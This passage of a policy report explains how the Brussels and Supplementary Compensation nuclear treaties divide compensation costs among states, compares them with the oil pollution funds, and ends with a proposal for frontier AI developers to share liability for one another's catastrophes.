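E's economy is too small to matter here, so this example assumes that only A, B, C and D are members. A has 20/27 of their combined GDP and 300/420 of their thermal power, so it pays €77.8 million of the share divided by GDP and €139.3 million of the share divided by thermal power.

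| € million | By GDP | By thermal power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.8 | 139.3 | 217.1 |
| B | 15.6 | 41.8 | 57.3 |
| C | 7.8 | 13.9 | 21.7 |
| D | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| All (rounded) | 105 | 195 | 300 |

These amounts are the same wherever the accident happens, so a state pays no surcharge for an accident at one of its own reactors. The other three states pay €278 million of the €300 million after an accident in C, but only €83 million after an accident in A.

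The formula uses the thermal power of each state's reactors on the day of the accident and its GDP from the year before. A state therefore cannot reduce its share by closing reactors after the accident, even though calls for funds can continue for decades.

Until the end of 2021, GDP and thermal power each determined half of the bill, according to the earlier text published by the OECD. Under those weights, A would pay €218.3 million of the same €300 million, B €54.4 million, C €21.8 million and D €5.6 million. The new weights cut D's bill by 30 per cent and raise B's by about 5 per cent. A's bill hardly changes, because its share of the members' GDP (74 per cent) is close to its share of their thermal power (71 per cent).

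The protocol gives no reason for the change, but governments most likely wanted the states that create the risk to bear more of the cost. Denmark and Norway, which have no nuclear power plants, signed the protocol and stood to pay less. Governments had already given reactors far more weight in the Convention on Supplementary Compensation seven years earlier.

### The formula of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation

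The Brussels formula divides a fixed sum, whereas Article IV of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation charges SDR 300 per megawatt and adds a further 10 per cent, which the members divide according to their UN rates:

Cᵢ = 300 × Pᵢ + 0.10 × (300 × P) × uᵢ / u

Here uᵢ is the state's UN rate for the year before the accident, and u is the total of all members' rates.

The reactors in the example bring in SDR 126 million, so the extra 10 per cent is SDR 12.6 million. A's UN rate is two-thirds of the members' total, and A therefore pays SDR 8.4 million of it. The formula gives these contributions before any cap:

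| SDR million | For reactors | By UN rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 8.4 | 98.4 |
| B | 27.0 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| C | 9.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All | 126.0 | 12.6 | 138.6 |

E would owe SDR 382, but the treaty exempts states that have no reactors and pay the minimum UN rate. E's rate still counts in the total u, so the other states do not cover E's share.

The IAEA describes the split as 90 per cent by nuclear capacity and 10 per cent by UN rate. The 10 per cent is added on top of the capacity-based amount, so the actual proportions are about 91 and 9. States with reactors also pay most of the part that depends on UN rates. *The Compensation Convention*, an article on the U.S. Department of Energy's website, estimates that countries with nuclear power plants would provide more than 98 per cent of the fund. In the example, A, B and C provide 99.7 per cent.

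The two formulas give similar results for these three states. A pays 72 per cent of the Brussels tier and 71 per cent of the other fund before the cap. The formulas differ most for D, which pays 1.3 per cent of the Brussels tier and 0.3 per cent of the other fund.

### The cap on large contributors

Without a limit, A would pay SDR 98.4 million towards an accident in any other member state. Article IV therefore limits each member's share of the fund to its UN rate plus 8 percentage points. The limit is 30 per cent for A, 15 per cent for B, 11 per cent for C and 9 per cent for D. It does not apply to the Installation State.

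| SDR million | Formula amount | Cap | Accident in C | Accident in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 98.4 |
| B | 29.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| C | 10.1 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fund | 138.6 | | 72.9 | 129.7 |

The fund is therefore SDR 73 million if the accident happens in C and SDR 130 million if it happens in A. The money available to victims of identical accidents could be very different, depending on which country's operator was liable.

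When the accident is in C, A and B pay SDR 66 million less than the formula gives. Nothing in the treaty text published by the Centre for International Law requires the other members to pay the difference. The IAEA's explanatory texts do not address the question directly, but their account of the negotiations suggests that no one pays it. The chairman wanted a fund of at least SDR 300 million and took the cap into account when he proposed his figures. If other members had to pay the difference, the cap would not change the total, and he would not have needed to account for it.

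British government figures also suggest that the caps already reduce the fund and that nobody makes up the difference. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) estimates the whole fund at about £120 million and the British contribution at about £6.6 million. Without caps, the 400,000 MW of nuclear capacity that the treaty needed to enter into force would give about £140 million. Canada and India, which both have nuclear power plants, have joined since then, so the uncapped total should now be higher.

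The treaty's wording is circular because the cap is a percentage of the members' total contributions, which are themselves subject to the cap. If the percentage applied to what members actually pay, each cut would lower the total and therefore the caps, and an accident in C would raise only SDR 19 million. According to *The Compensation Convention*, the percentage applies to what the fund would be without the cap, which gives the SDR 73 million above. Even then, A provides 57 per cent of what members actually pay, although its cap is 30 per cent.

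### Why protect the largest member

The IAEA explains the cap as a temporary measure. Without it, while few states with reactors belonged to the treaty, one or two with large nuclear industries could have had to pay an excessive share.

The cap can also help victims if it persuades such a state to join. If A stayed out, an accident in C would raise only SDR 16 million, because B's cap would be 15 per cent of a much smaller total. If A joins, the fund is SDR 73 million, even though A pays less than half its formula amount. The negotiators wanted the United States to join, which gave them a strong reason to accept a cap.

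Victims bear the cost of this protection, losing SDR 66 million after an accident in C. The protection also weakens the principle that states should pay for the risk they create, because the states with the most reactors benefit most.

The negotiators found the cap difficult to settle and, according to the IAEA, had to resume their final session to agree on a text for the 1997 diplomatic conference. At the conference, Belgium, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal proposed the exception for the Installation State, which was adopted. A state therefore cannot use the cap to limit its payment when one of its own operators is liable. In practice, much of the money for an accident in a large nuclear state comes from that state. After an accident in A, the other members provide only SDR 31 million.

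Each state's cap rises by one percentage point when the members' combined thermal power reaches 625,000 MW, and by another for each further 75,000 MW. If three more states join, each with 160,000 MW and a UN rate of 9 per cent, the combined total becomes 900,000 MW and A's cap rises by four points to 34 per cent. A's share under the formula falls to 33.6 per cent, so the cap no longer reduces what A pays. No other member reaches its cap either, so the fund is SDR 297 million wherever the accident happens.

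### Megawatts as a measure of risk

Thermal power is a rough measure of risk because it does not account for a reactor's age, safety record or distance from a border. Both treaties count the full power that a reactor is licensed to produce, even if it has stood idle for years. Japanese reactors that have not run since the Fukushima accident in 2011 therefore still count, unless their operators have permanently removed the fuel.

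Neither formula counts nuclear installations other than reactors, although both treaties cover accidents at them. According to the IAEA, a state with such installations but no reactors contributes on the same basis as a state with no nuclear industry. During the negotiations, some delegations wanted to count reprocessing plants, which recover uranium and plutonium from used fuel, but too few agreed. The members could add other types of installation through a simplified procedure, but only if all of them accept the change.

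Megawatts are easy to verify, and a formula for AI would need a measure that is just as hard to dispute. A regulator has already fixed each reactor's figure in its licence, so the members do not have to agree on whose reactors are dangerous. Each government reports its reactors to the keeper of the list, which is the Belgian government for the Brussels convention and the IAEA for the other treaty. Other members have three months to object to an entry.

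Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, an objection that the members cannot settle goes to the treaty's dispute procedure. Britain, like the United States, planned to opt out of the procedure's binding stages, which would prevent other members from forcing a ruling on the figures these two governments report.

### What states without reactors should pay

Both treaties base contributions partly on ability to pay, since the states with the most reactors might be short of money. This also brings in money from states without reactors, whose residents can claim on the fund too.

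The two measures treat poorer countries differently. Under the Brussels formula, a large poor country and a small rich one with the same GDP pay the same amount on this part of the bill. UN rates must fall between 0.001 and 22 per cent, and they are reduced for countries with low income per head or heavy debts. That makes UN rates better suited to a treaty open to the whole world, whereas the Brussels members are mostly wealthy.

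At the 1997 conference, New Zealand's proposal to exempt states without reactors from paying lost by one vote, and the question has been in dispute since. On 13 January 2026, members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation adopted by consensus an amendment that would exempt every state without a reactor, whatever its UN rate. The preamble, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), calls this "a more equitable allocation of financial burden". It adds that the world can gain the full benefits of a global liability system only if states without reactors also join.

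The amendment would exempt members without reactors from paying into the fund. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), only two of the twelve members, Benin and Montenegro, have no reactor, and exempting them would reduce the fund by SDR 3,756, or about £4,000. The department expects Britain to benefit if more states join, because British companies would face fewer lawsuits outside the treaty system.

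The department says the amendment does not affect the contributions of states with reactors. This is not quite true for a state that has reached its cap, because the cap is a percentage of the total. If D stopped paying its SDR 0.4 million in the example, A and B together would also pay about SDR 170,000 less after an accident in C.

The new rule also has odd results for some states. Ghana and Morocco have no nuclear power plants, but they would still contribute according to their UN rates because their research reactors count as reactors. New Zealand, which has no reactor, would pay nothing if it joined, although it is much richer than either.

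The amendment takes effect only when every member has ratified it, including any state that joins in the meantime.

### When a reactor starts and stops counting

Under the Brussels convention, a reactor counts from the day it first sustains a chain reaction (first criticality). Until it has a final operating licence, the formula uses its planned thermal power. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a reactor counts slightly earlier, from the first loading of fuel.

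Under both treaties, a reactor that has been switched off still counts until the operator has permanently removed all the fuel from the core and stored it safely under approved procedures.

Germany shut down eight reactors in 2011, under the old Brussels text. That text stated when a reactor began to count toward a member's contribution but not when it stopped, so members could have disagreed about whether Germany still had to contribute for the eight reactors. Three more shut down on 31 December 2021, the last day the old text was in force, and Germany's last three on 15 April 2023. Under the new rule, those six continued to count after shutdown until their operators had removed and safely stored the fuel.

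The rule does not define safe storage. Used fuel usually cools for several years in a pool at the plant before operators move it to dry containers. If the pool counts as safe storage, a reactor could leave the calculation soon after it closes. If the fuel must first go into containers, Germany could keep paying for a closed reactor for years longer.

Even with no reactors counted, Germany would still pay a share based on its GDP. Its GDP is nearly a quarter of the Brussels members' total, so it would owe roughly €25 million of the €300 million. Its residents could still claim from the shared tier if a French or Swiss reactor contaminated German territory.

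When a state closes its reactors, the other members make up the drop in its contribution under the Brussels formula, while under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation the fund shrinks and victims bear the loss. Suppose B closes all its reactors and stores the fuel. Under the Brussels formula, B's contribution falls from €57.3 million to €15.6 million, but the tier stays at €300 million. A then pays €255.1 million, €38 million more than before, although nothing has changed in A. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, the fund after an accident in C would fall from SDR 73 million to SDR 45 million.

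### When a new state joins

If the Brussels tier stayed at €300 million when a state joined, the existing members would each pay less but victims would gain nothing. Article 12bis, which the 2004 protocol added, therefore increases the tier. The increase is

T × (0.35 × Gₙ / G + 0.65 × Pₙ / P)

where Gₙ and Pₙ are the new member's GDP and thermal power, and G and P are the totals for the existing members. The members round the result up to the next thousand euros.

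Suppose state F, with a GDP of €3 trillion and 60,000 MW of thermal power, joins A, B, C and D. The tier grows by €39.5 million, to €339.5 million, and F contributes about €39.5 million, so in effect it pays for the extra protection. The older members' costs stay almost the same, with A's bill rising by about €0.1 million and B's falling by about the same amount.

This increase happens only once and depends on the new member's GDP in the year before it joins and the reactors it lists at the time. Article 12bis does not reduce the tier if a state later closes its reactors. If F closed its reactors ten years after joining, its contribution would fall by €27.6 million, but the tier would remain at €339.5 million and the other members would have to cover the whole difference.

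The Convention on Supplementary Compensation needs no special rule, because each new reactor automatically adds SDR 300 per megawatt. However, the cap means that existing members may also pay more when a state joins. If F joined with a UN rate of 3 per cent, the fund for an accident in C would grow from SDR 73 million to SDR 99 million, but F would pay only SDR 17 million of the increase. Nearly all the rest would come from A and B, whose caps rise with the total. A would pay SDR 6 million more. In return, the other members would provide SDR 52 million after an accident in A, up from SDR 31 million.

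## How much the shared tiers cover, and how dependable they are

Evacuees from the Fukushima accident had received more than ¥11 trillion in compensation by late 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association. That is about forty times the €1.5 billion available after an accident in a Brussels state. No government has called for the shared money under either treaty, so nobody knows how promptly the others would pay.

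### Measured against Fukushima

The ¥11 trillion is a fairer measure than the full cost of the disaster because it excludes the cost of dismantling the wrecked reactors, which neither treaty would cover.

The fund of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation has no fixed size. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2019) put it at SDR 107.4 million in February 2019. In 2025 the British government estimated it at £120 million, or about SDR 113 million. The difference between the two figures is roughly the size of Britain's contribution. The fund would be larger for an accident in the United States, because the American contribution would be uncapped.

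The table converts these sums at ¥180 to the euro and ¥155 to the dollar, roughly the rates of late 2025.

| Money available | Amount | In yen | Part of ¥11 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three Brussels tiers | €1.5 billion | ¥270 billion | 2.5% |
| Brussels shared tier alone | €300 million | ¥54 billion | 0.5% |
| Supplementary Compensation, minimum first tier plus fund | SDR 413 million | ¥90 billion | 0.8% |
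| Supplementary Compensation fund alone | SDR 113 million | ¥25 billion | 0.2% |

Japan made many of its payments when the yen was worth more, so the percentages would be even lower at the exchange rates of the time.

The World Nuclear Association, an industry group with an interest in the matter, argues that Fukushima cost so much because the government kept people out of areas with low radiation for years and compensated them generously. Other governments might be less cautious, but even a tenth of the bill would be ¥1.1 trillion, four times the Brussels total.

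Smaller accidents have cost too little to reach the shared tiers. American insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and a 1999 accident at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai-mura cost the plant's insurer and parent company ¥14.5 billion. Either treaty's first tier would have covered both. The Brussels shared tier is not needed if the damage is below €1.2 billion, can settle all the remaining claims only up to €1.5 billion, and makes little difference far above that. An AI tier with fixed thresholds would have the same weakness, and its drafters would have no past catastrophes to help them set those thresholds.

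In Japan, the operator's compulsory security was only ¥120 billion, and a new state-backed body covered the shortfall with money from the nuclear power companies and from government bonds. According to the World Nuclear Association, developed countries tacitly accept that the Installation State will cover whatever the treaties do not. Victims of a very large accident therefore depend mainly on that state's wealth and willingness to pay, as they would if there were no shared tier.

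### If every state with reactors joined

The world's reactors, including idle ones, can generate roughly 400,000 MW of electricity. A reactor produces about three times as much heat as electricity, so their combined thermal power is about 1.2 million MW. At SDR 300 per megawatt, that comes to SDR 360 million, and the extra 10 per cent brings the fund to SDR 396 million, or about US$550 million. With that many members, each state's cap would be its UN rate plus 16 percentage points, and no state would reach it.

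Universal membership would multiply today's fund by three and a half, but the fund would still cover less than 1 per cent of the Fukushima compensation. To cover all of it, members would have to pay about SDR 38,000 per megawatt, nearly 130 times the present rate. Britain's bill for one foreign accident would rise from £6.6 million to more than £800 million.

The rate has not changed since 1997, and the treaty does not index it to inflation. Members can raise the amounts through a simplified procedure, set out in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). A third of them must ask for a meeting, the change must pass with no votes against it, and all members must then accept it within 36 months, so one government that fails to reply in time blocks the increase.

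### Eighteen years to take effect

Governments adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in September 1997, but it did not enter into force until 15 April 2015, mainly because its members had to have 400,000 MW of reactor capacity between them. American reactors supply roughly three-quarters of that, so the treaty needed the United States and at least one other country with a large nuclear industry.

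France was the obvious candidate to take the total past the threshold, but according to the World Nuclear Association it backed the Paris Convention and the Joint Protocol while the United States backed the new treaty. Other countries waited to see which would prevail. The two governments settled their differences in a joint statement in August 2013, and Japan's ratification in early 2015 took the total past the threshold. Japan's foreign minister had said in 2013 that the reason for joining was to make it easier for foreign companies to help clean up Fukushima, not to compensate future victims.

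The Brussels reform took just as long. Governments signed the protocols in February 2004, but the protocols did not take effect until 1 January 2022, after the last members had ratified. If a French reactor had failed in December 2021, victims could have drawn on about €850 million, made up of €700 million from the operator, which French law already required, and €150 million from the old shared tier. A month later, they could have drawn on €1.5 billion.

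Thirteen states now belong to the Brussels convention: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The other treaty has twelve members: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

China, South Korea, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran have reactors but belong to no nuclear liability treaty. Russia belongs only to the Vienna Convention, which has no shared tier. Chinese law sets the operator's liability at CNY 300 million (about €44 million), with state money up to CNY 800 million. Foreign victims would have no treaty right to any of this money.

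In 2024 the IAEA's *International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability (INLEX)* reported that three-quarters of the world's operating power reactors fell under at least one liability treaty, but called participation too low. A smaller proportion are covered by compensation shared between states, because the three-quarters include reactors under the Vienna Convention, which doesn't provide it. About 78 reactors operate under that convention, and of the countries that run them, only Argentina, Romania and the United Arab Emirates have joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which does.

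Suppose a Slovak reactor contaminates a farm in Hungary. Both countries belong to the Vienna Convention, so the farmer can claim on the operator's insurance, which must be at least €300 million. If that runs out, he has no shared tier to draw on. If his farm were in Austria, which has ratified none of these treaties, he would have no treaty claim on the insurance either.

### Promises that nobody has tested

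Every well-known accident fell outside the shared tiers. Ukraine joined the Vienna Convention ten years after Chernobyl, and Russia joined nineteen years after. Japan belonged to no liability treaty at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation was not yet in force. No accident since the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2019 analysis is known to have come near the thresholds, so whether members would pay can be judged only from the treaty text and the members' incentives.

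A government that has joined is legally bound to contribute, but in most countries it still needs the legislature to vote the money. The British Treasury has approved the contingent liability in advance, which should make a request for £6.6 million fairly routine. Elsewhere, legislatures have kept more discretion over nuclear compensation. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table, Canada provides public money above its operators' cover only if Parliament appropriates it, and in Japan the Diet determines the amount. Those entries concern national money for accidents at home, and a legislature could be slower to vote money for foreign victims, who are not its voters.

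Article VII of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation obliges members to provide funds when "they are actually required", but it sets no deadline in days and no penalty for paying late. No article requires the other members to cover an unpaid share or provides for suspending the member that owes it. In the earlier example, State A provides SDR 41.6 million of the SDR 72.9 million available after an accident in State C. If A did not pay, victims would lose more than half of the fund, while A's own residents could still claim after the next accident elsewhere.

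The legal remedies are slow. Under this treaty, the parties to a dispute first hold six months of talks. If the dispute then goes to arbitration, they have another six months to agree on how to organise it before either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice or the UN Secretary-General to appoint the arbitrators, so a year may pass before anyone hears the case. Britain planned to opt out of binding settlement, but a state that does so also cannot use it to collect from others.

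A Brussels member can go to the European Nuclear Energy Tribunal, but only after at least nine months of talks and meetings. No state has ever called for the shared tier, so the tribunal has never had to rule on an unpaid contribution.

Under Article XXIII, a state that leaves the Convention on Supplementary Compensation still owes its share for any accident that happened before its departure. Leaving does free it from paying for later accidents, and a costly accident might prompt several members to leave, which would shrink the fund for later victims. A state also ceases to be a member if it leaves its base treaty without adopting the rules of the Annex, or if it has a nuclear power plant and leaves the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

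The best reason to expect states to pay is that the sums are small. Refusing to pay £6.6 million would save the British government very little and would embarrass it before allies whose money it might need later. That reasoning would be much weaker at £800 million, so a fund large enough to matter after an accident like Fukushima would be harder to rely on.

### One country in both treaties

The United Kingdom is the only state that belongs to both shared tiers. It deposited its accession to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation on 3 October 2025, and the law firm Burges Salmon's *Promoting Investable Nuclear Energy* (2025) noted that it was the first party to the revised Paris and Brussels conventions to do so. Its membership and the necessary changes to British law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the government's *Notice of commencement* (2026).

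Twelve days later British delegates took part in the conference that agreed to an amendment exempting states without reactors from paying. Britain had not ratified the amendment when the government put it before Parliament in April 2026, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero expected members to ratify it quickly.

For now, Britain would have to pay under both treaties only if an accident at one of its own installations caused enough damage. It would then owe its share of the €300 million as well as its contribution to the other treaty's fund, and the other members of both treaties would also have to pay. After an accident in France, only the Brussels members would have to pay, and after one in Canada, only the members of the other treaty would.

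The overlap would grow with each Brussels member that followed. If France joined, it would pay into both funds after a British accident, and Britain would do the same after a French one. Article 14(d) of the revised Brussels convention lets one payment count under both treaties, but only once the other twelve Brussels members have joined. Until then the early joiners carry the extra cost, which gives each government a reason to wait.

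Victims, however, would prefer that members pay twice, because more money is then available after an accident in a state that belongs to both treaties. Once one payment counts for both, that extra money is no longer available.

Compensation was not the British government's main reason for joining the treaty. When a parliamentary committee asked what Britain would gain, given that most members are far away, the department replied, in answers published by the UK Parliament, that British victims could already claim for accidents in most of western Europe. It placed more weight on investors and suppliers, who fear lawsuits in countries that do not channel claims to the operator.

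Neither the 2004 protocols nor the Convention on Supplementary Compensation extends to the Crown Dependencies, which include the Channel Islands, near the French coast. The department planned to consider extending all the treaties to them together.

### The case for a small fund

Defenders of the system argue that its rules on who is liable and which court decides are worth more than the fund. After the Fukushima accident, claimants sued the operator and the reactor's supplier in American courts, although Japanese law made the operator solely responsible. The American courts heard the claims because Japan and the United States then had no treaty on the subject. The department told the committee that the cases failed but took almost ten years and cost a great deal in legal fees. If both countries had belonged to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 2011, the claims would have gone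 to Japanese courts.

The IAEA stresses that the conventions offer victims prompt and equal payment without long litigation. It has an interest in saying so, because it promotes nuclear power and wants more states to join, but the dairy farmer would have real difficulty suing a foreign operator.

This argument supports the liability rules better than it supports the fund, because the Vienna Convention also has a single court and a single liable company, without any shared money. The fund adds a reason for states without reactors to accept these rules. Their residents give up the chance to sue at home or to sue a wealthy supplier, and in return they get priority for half of the fund. The fund is SDR 113 million, so that half is worth about US$80 million, which is modest compensation for those rights if the accident is large.

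A less noticed clause could be worth far more to them. If a member uses Article XII to pay compensation beyond the two tiers, it cannot exclude damage in a member state without nuclear installations on the ground that this state offers nothing similar in return. Suppose a government spends €60 billion of its own money after an accident, roughly what Japan has spent, and the dairy farmer lives across the border in such a state. The government could not refuse to compensate him for lack of reciprocity, and his share of the €60 billion might be many times what he could get from the fund. However, the clause does not oblige any government to spend the extra money, and it prevents a government from excluding him only on this one ground.

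Article XII also allows groups of members to set up additional regional funds, as long as the other members owe nothing more. Many governments have used their own laws to go beyond the minimums. Germany requires €2.5 billion of security for each nuclear power plant, the American industry has about US$15.5 billion of cover, and Britain is raising its operators' liability to €1.2 billion in 2027. An increase in either shared tier, however, needs the agreement of every member.

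## Whether taxpayers or the industry should finally pay

Both nuclear conventions require states to pay their contributions to the shared tier from public funds. Under national law, a government can then leave the cost with taxpayers or recover the money from companies, as the United States has decided to do. For oil spills, governments have set up an international fund that companies pay into directly, and states normally owe nothing.

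### Leaving the cost with taxpayers

General taxation is the simplest source of the money. Britain's estimated contribution of £6.6 million for one foreign accident comes to about ten pence per resident, and the Treasury can pay it without working out how much each company should owe. The payment also doesn't depend on any company surviving the accident.

However, taxpayers pay, while investors and suppliers gain most from the treaty, since Britain joined mainly for their sake. If a British company's valve fails in a Canadian reactor, channelling protects the company from the victims' claims, and British taxpayers help to compensate the victims.

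### The American rule

Congress put the cost on suppliers shortly before the United States ratified the convention in 2008. Section 934 of the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 requires American nuclear suppliers to reimburse the government for its contribution after an accident abroad that American liability law does not cover. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018), Congress found that suppliers benefit from the convention because it replaces potentially open-ended liability with predictable rules.

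The American contribution would be modest. If the members' reactors total about 500,000 MW, the fund before any cap is SDR 165 million, and the 30 per cent cap limits the American share to about SDR 50 million, or US$70 million.

Suppliers owe nothing until an accident happens. The U.S. Department of Energy would then charge each of them a premium, a method known as retrospective risk pooling. The law requires the premiums to reflect risk. *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014), the department's proposed rule for setting them, offered two alternatives. A supplier's share could depend on the risk of the goods or services it exported, or on the risk of the nuclear sector that bought them. Suppose one firm sells emergency cooling pumps to foreign power stations and another sells radiation badges. The pump maker would pay much more than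 the badge maker under the first alternative, while the second would put both firms in the same risk group.

The department used "risk" to mean the likelihood that a supplier's goods would contribute to an accident and expose the supplier to claims. Each firm would therefore pay roughly in proportion to the liability the treaty protects it from.

About fifteen companies and industry bodies commented, and most supported the treaty but disliked the rule. They doubted the department's estimate of how many firms the rule would cover and complained that no firm could predict its own bill. Some objected to counting the value of exports, because the law does not list it among the risk factors, while others wanted export revenue to count.

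Many also wanted a cap on what any one supplier could owe. The department pointed out that the law makes suppliers pay the whole contribution, so capping one supplier's bill would raise the others'. If three suppliers owed US$40 million, US$15 million and US$5 million, a cap of US$30 million would raise the two smaller bills to US$22.5 million and US$7.5 million. Under the treaty's own cap, victims bear the amount above the limit instead.

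Some firms wanted Congress to reconsider making the industry pay. They argued that the charge discourages exports and that no other member of the convention imposes such a charge. They also wanted an exception for accidents in countries whose laws break the convention's rules or whose plants are unusually dangerous. The department recommended leaving the law as it was and promised a revised proposal.

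The U.S. Department of Energy has not finished the rule. As of May 2025, its page on the rulemaking listed the 2018 report as the latest step, more than seventeen years after Congress passed the law. If Romania called for funds today, the United States would still owe its contribution to the other members. The government would probably have to pay first, with no settled formula for collecting the money from suppliers.

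### The oil funds

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) are two intergovernmental bodies that share a secretariat in London. They pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner and its insurer do not cover all the damage. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the main body, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states, and the Funds and a predecessor have paid £823 million since 1978.

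Shipowners pay the first tier of compensation for an oil spill, and companies that receive oil pay the next. The *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* (1992), which set up the 1992 Fund, explains in its preamble that oil cargo interests should share the cost of spills with the shipping industry.

IOPC Funds (2025) sets out how the levy works. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year has to contribute. The state reports each contributor's name and tonnage to the Funds' director. An assembly of the member states decides how much money to raise, and the director divides that sum by the tonnage received in all member states to get a rate per tonne. The director then invoices each contributor directly. A state owes these contributions itself only if it has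 volunteered to pay them under Article 14 of the treaty.

In June 2024 the tanker Marine Honour collided with a dredger in Singapore and spilled about 400 cubic metres of fuel oil. The assembly levied £30 million, due by March 2025, and another £15 million, due by March 2026. Contributors had received 1.44 billion tonnes of oil in 2023, so the second levy came to just over one penny per tonne, or about £104,000 for a refinery that had received 10 million tonnes.

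The assembly sets each levy before it knows the final cost, and the Funds return what they don't spend. After the 1999 Erika spill off France, they collected £118 million and later gave back £51.2 million.

This system can pay even when nobody can find the polluter. The barge Gulfstream sank off Tobago in February 2024 with no insurer, and investigators have not established who owned it. By the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million) in compensation. No company in the country received any of the oil on which the Fund levies contributions in 2024, so importers in other countries were in effect paying the compensation.

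Each government must still make the companies in its territory pay, and a state that fails to report them must compensate the Fund for any resulting loss. Thirty members had reports outstanding at the end of 2025, but companies had paid 98 per cent of the contributions due on the reports submitted. If a state's reports or its companies' payments fall two years behind, the Fund defers paying that government's own claims for a spill, while other victims can still collect. The nuclear conventions have no comparable penalty.

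States take on more financial responsibility in the Supplementary Fund, an optional tier with 34 members. The fund treats every member as having received at least one million tonnes of oil, and if the actual amount is lower, the government pays the contributions on the difference. According to the IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026), ten states would have received a bill if the fund had levied contributions for that year. No spill has yet required money from this fund.

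### Whether public money makes operators careless

In economic terms, a company takes the right amount of care only if it faces the full cost of the accidents it might cause. In *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy* (2009), Faure and Fiore, two scholars of law and economics, argue that the nuclear conventions do not meet this condition and that operators receive two subsidies: the law limits their liability, which also lowers their insurance premiums, and the state takes over the remaining costs.

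Suppose a safety upgrade costs €100,000 a year and removes a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a €2 billion accident. The upgrade prevents €200,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But an operator that owes at most €700 million saves only €70,000 a year in expected liability, so a purely commercial operator would not install it unless a regulator required it.

In this example the liability limit means the operator would not pay the other €1.3 billion whether or not governments stepped in, so public money helps the victims without changing the operator's calculation. The objection to the shared tier is therefore partly political, because governments may find a low limit easier to defend when public money covers losses above it. The tier directly reduces what an operator pays only when Article 9(c) of the Brussels convention makes the members pay before an operator with unlimited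 liability has run out of money, which can save that operator up to €300 million.

The alternative to taxpayer funding is to make the operators insure each other. American law originally provided US$60 million from the operator's cover and US$500 million from public funds. Since a revision in 1975, retrospective premiums have replaced the public money. Every licensed operator in the country has to pay them after a serious accident at one plant. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, put the total available at US$10.76 billion after a further change in 2005. They contrast the American system with the international conventions, whose members increased public funding after Chernobyl.

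A pool of this kind can promise large sums because nobody has to set the money aside beforehand. European operators, by contrast, were apparently struggling in 2008 to find insurance for €700 million. Under such a pool, the operators' total liability still has a ceiling, so the first subsidy remains. Charging every operator the same premium doesn't reward the careful ones, which is why Faure (2016) argues that contributions to compensation schemes should depend on risk. A pool also needs enough members to share the cost, and a purely French one would have only EDF, which runs every nuclear power station in France.

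### The case for keeping the state on the hook

Defenders of public money have two replies. The first, from the World Nuclear Association, is that a state that chooses nuclear power must carry the largest losses. Faure and Fiore accept that this argument had political support in the 1950s but doubt that it justifies subsidising a mature industry. The defenders are right, though, that industry money can run out. The American industry's current cover of US$15.5 billion would have paid about a fifth of the compensation for Fukushima. Operators could promise more, but at some point the premiums would bankrupt them as well.

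The other reply is that a government licenses the plants on its territory and decides how many inspectors to hire. If companies paid for everything, a government could save money by inspecting poorly and owe nothing after an accident.

This is a good argument for charging the state where the accident began, but not for charging the others. It fits the second Brussels tier, which the Installation State pays alone unless it passes the cost to its operators. The shared tier is a poor fit because a Brussels member's share is the same wherever the accident happens, so it does not penalize poor supervision.

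### Charging AI developers

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (October 2025), the law student Ben Gil Friedman proposes that if a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other developers must cover the rest together. In American states, when an insurer fails, the other insurers similarly pay its policyholders through a guaranty association.

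Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests a formula that combines measures such as a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products, much as the American deposit insurer sets banks' charges. A developer that lowered its risk would owe less if a rival caused a catastrophe.

Friedman mainly aims to change developers' behaviour before a catastrophe happens. Developers that expect to pay for each other's failures have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools. They might also set up a mutual insurer with stricter terms for careless members. One worry is moral hazard, meaning that a developer may take more risk because others will share the cost. Friedman's simplest remedy is to charge the others only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own means. He also considers charging them sooner, in case the developer's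 collapse would itself be harmful, and treating their payments as loans that the developer must repay.

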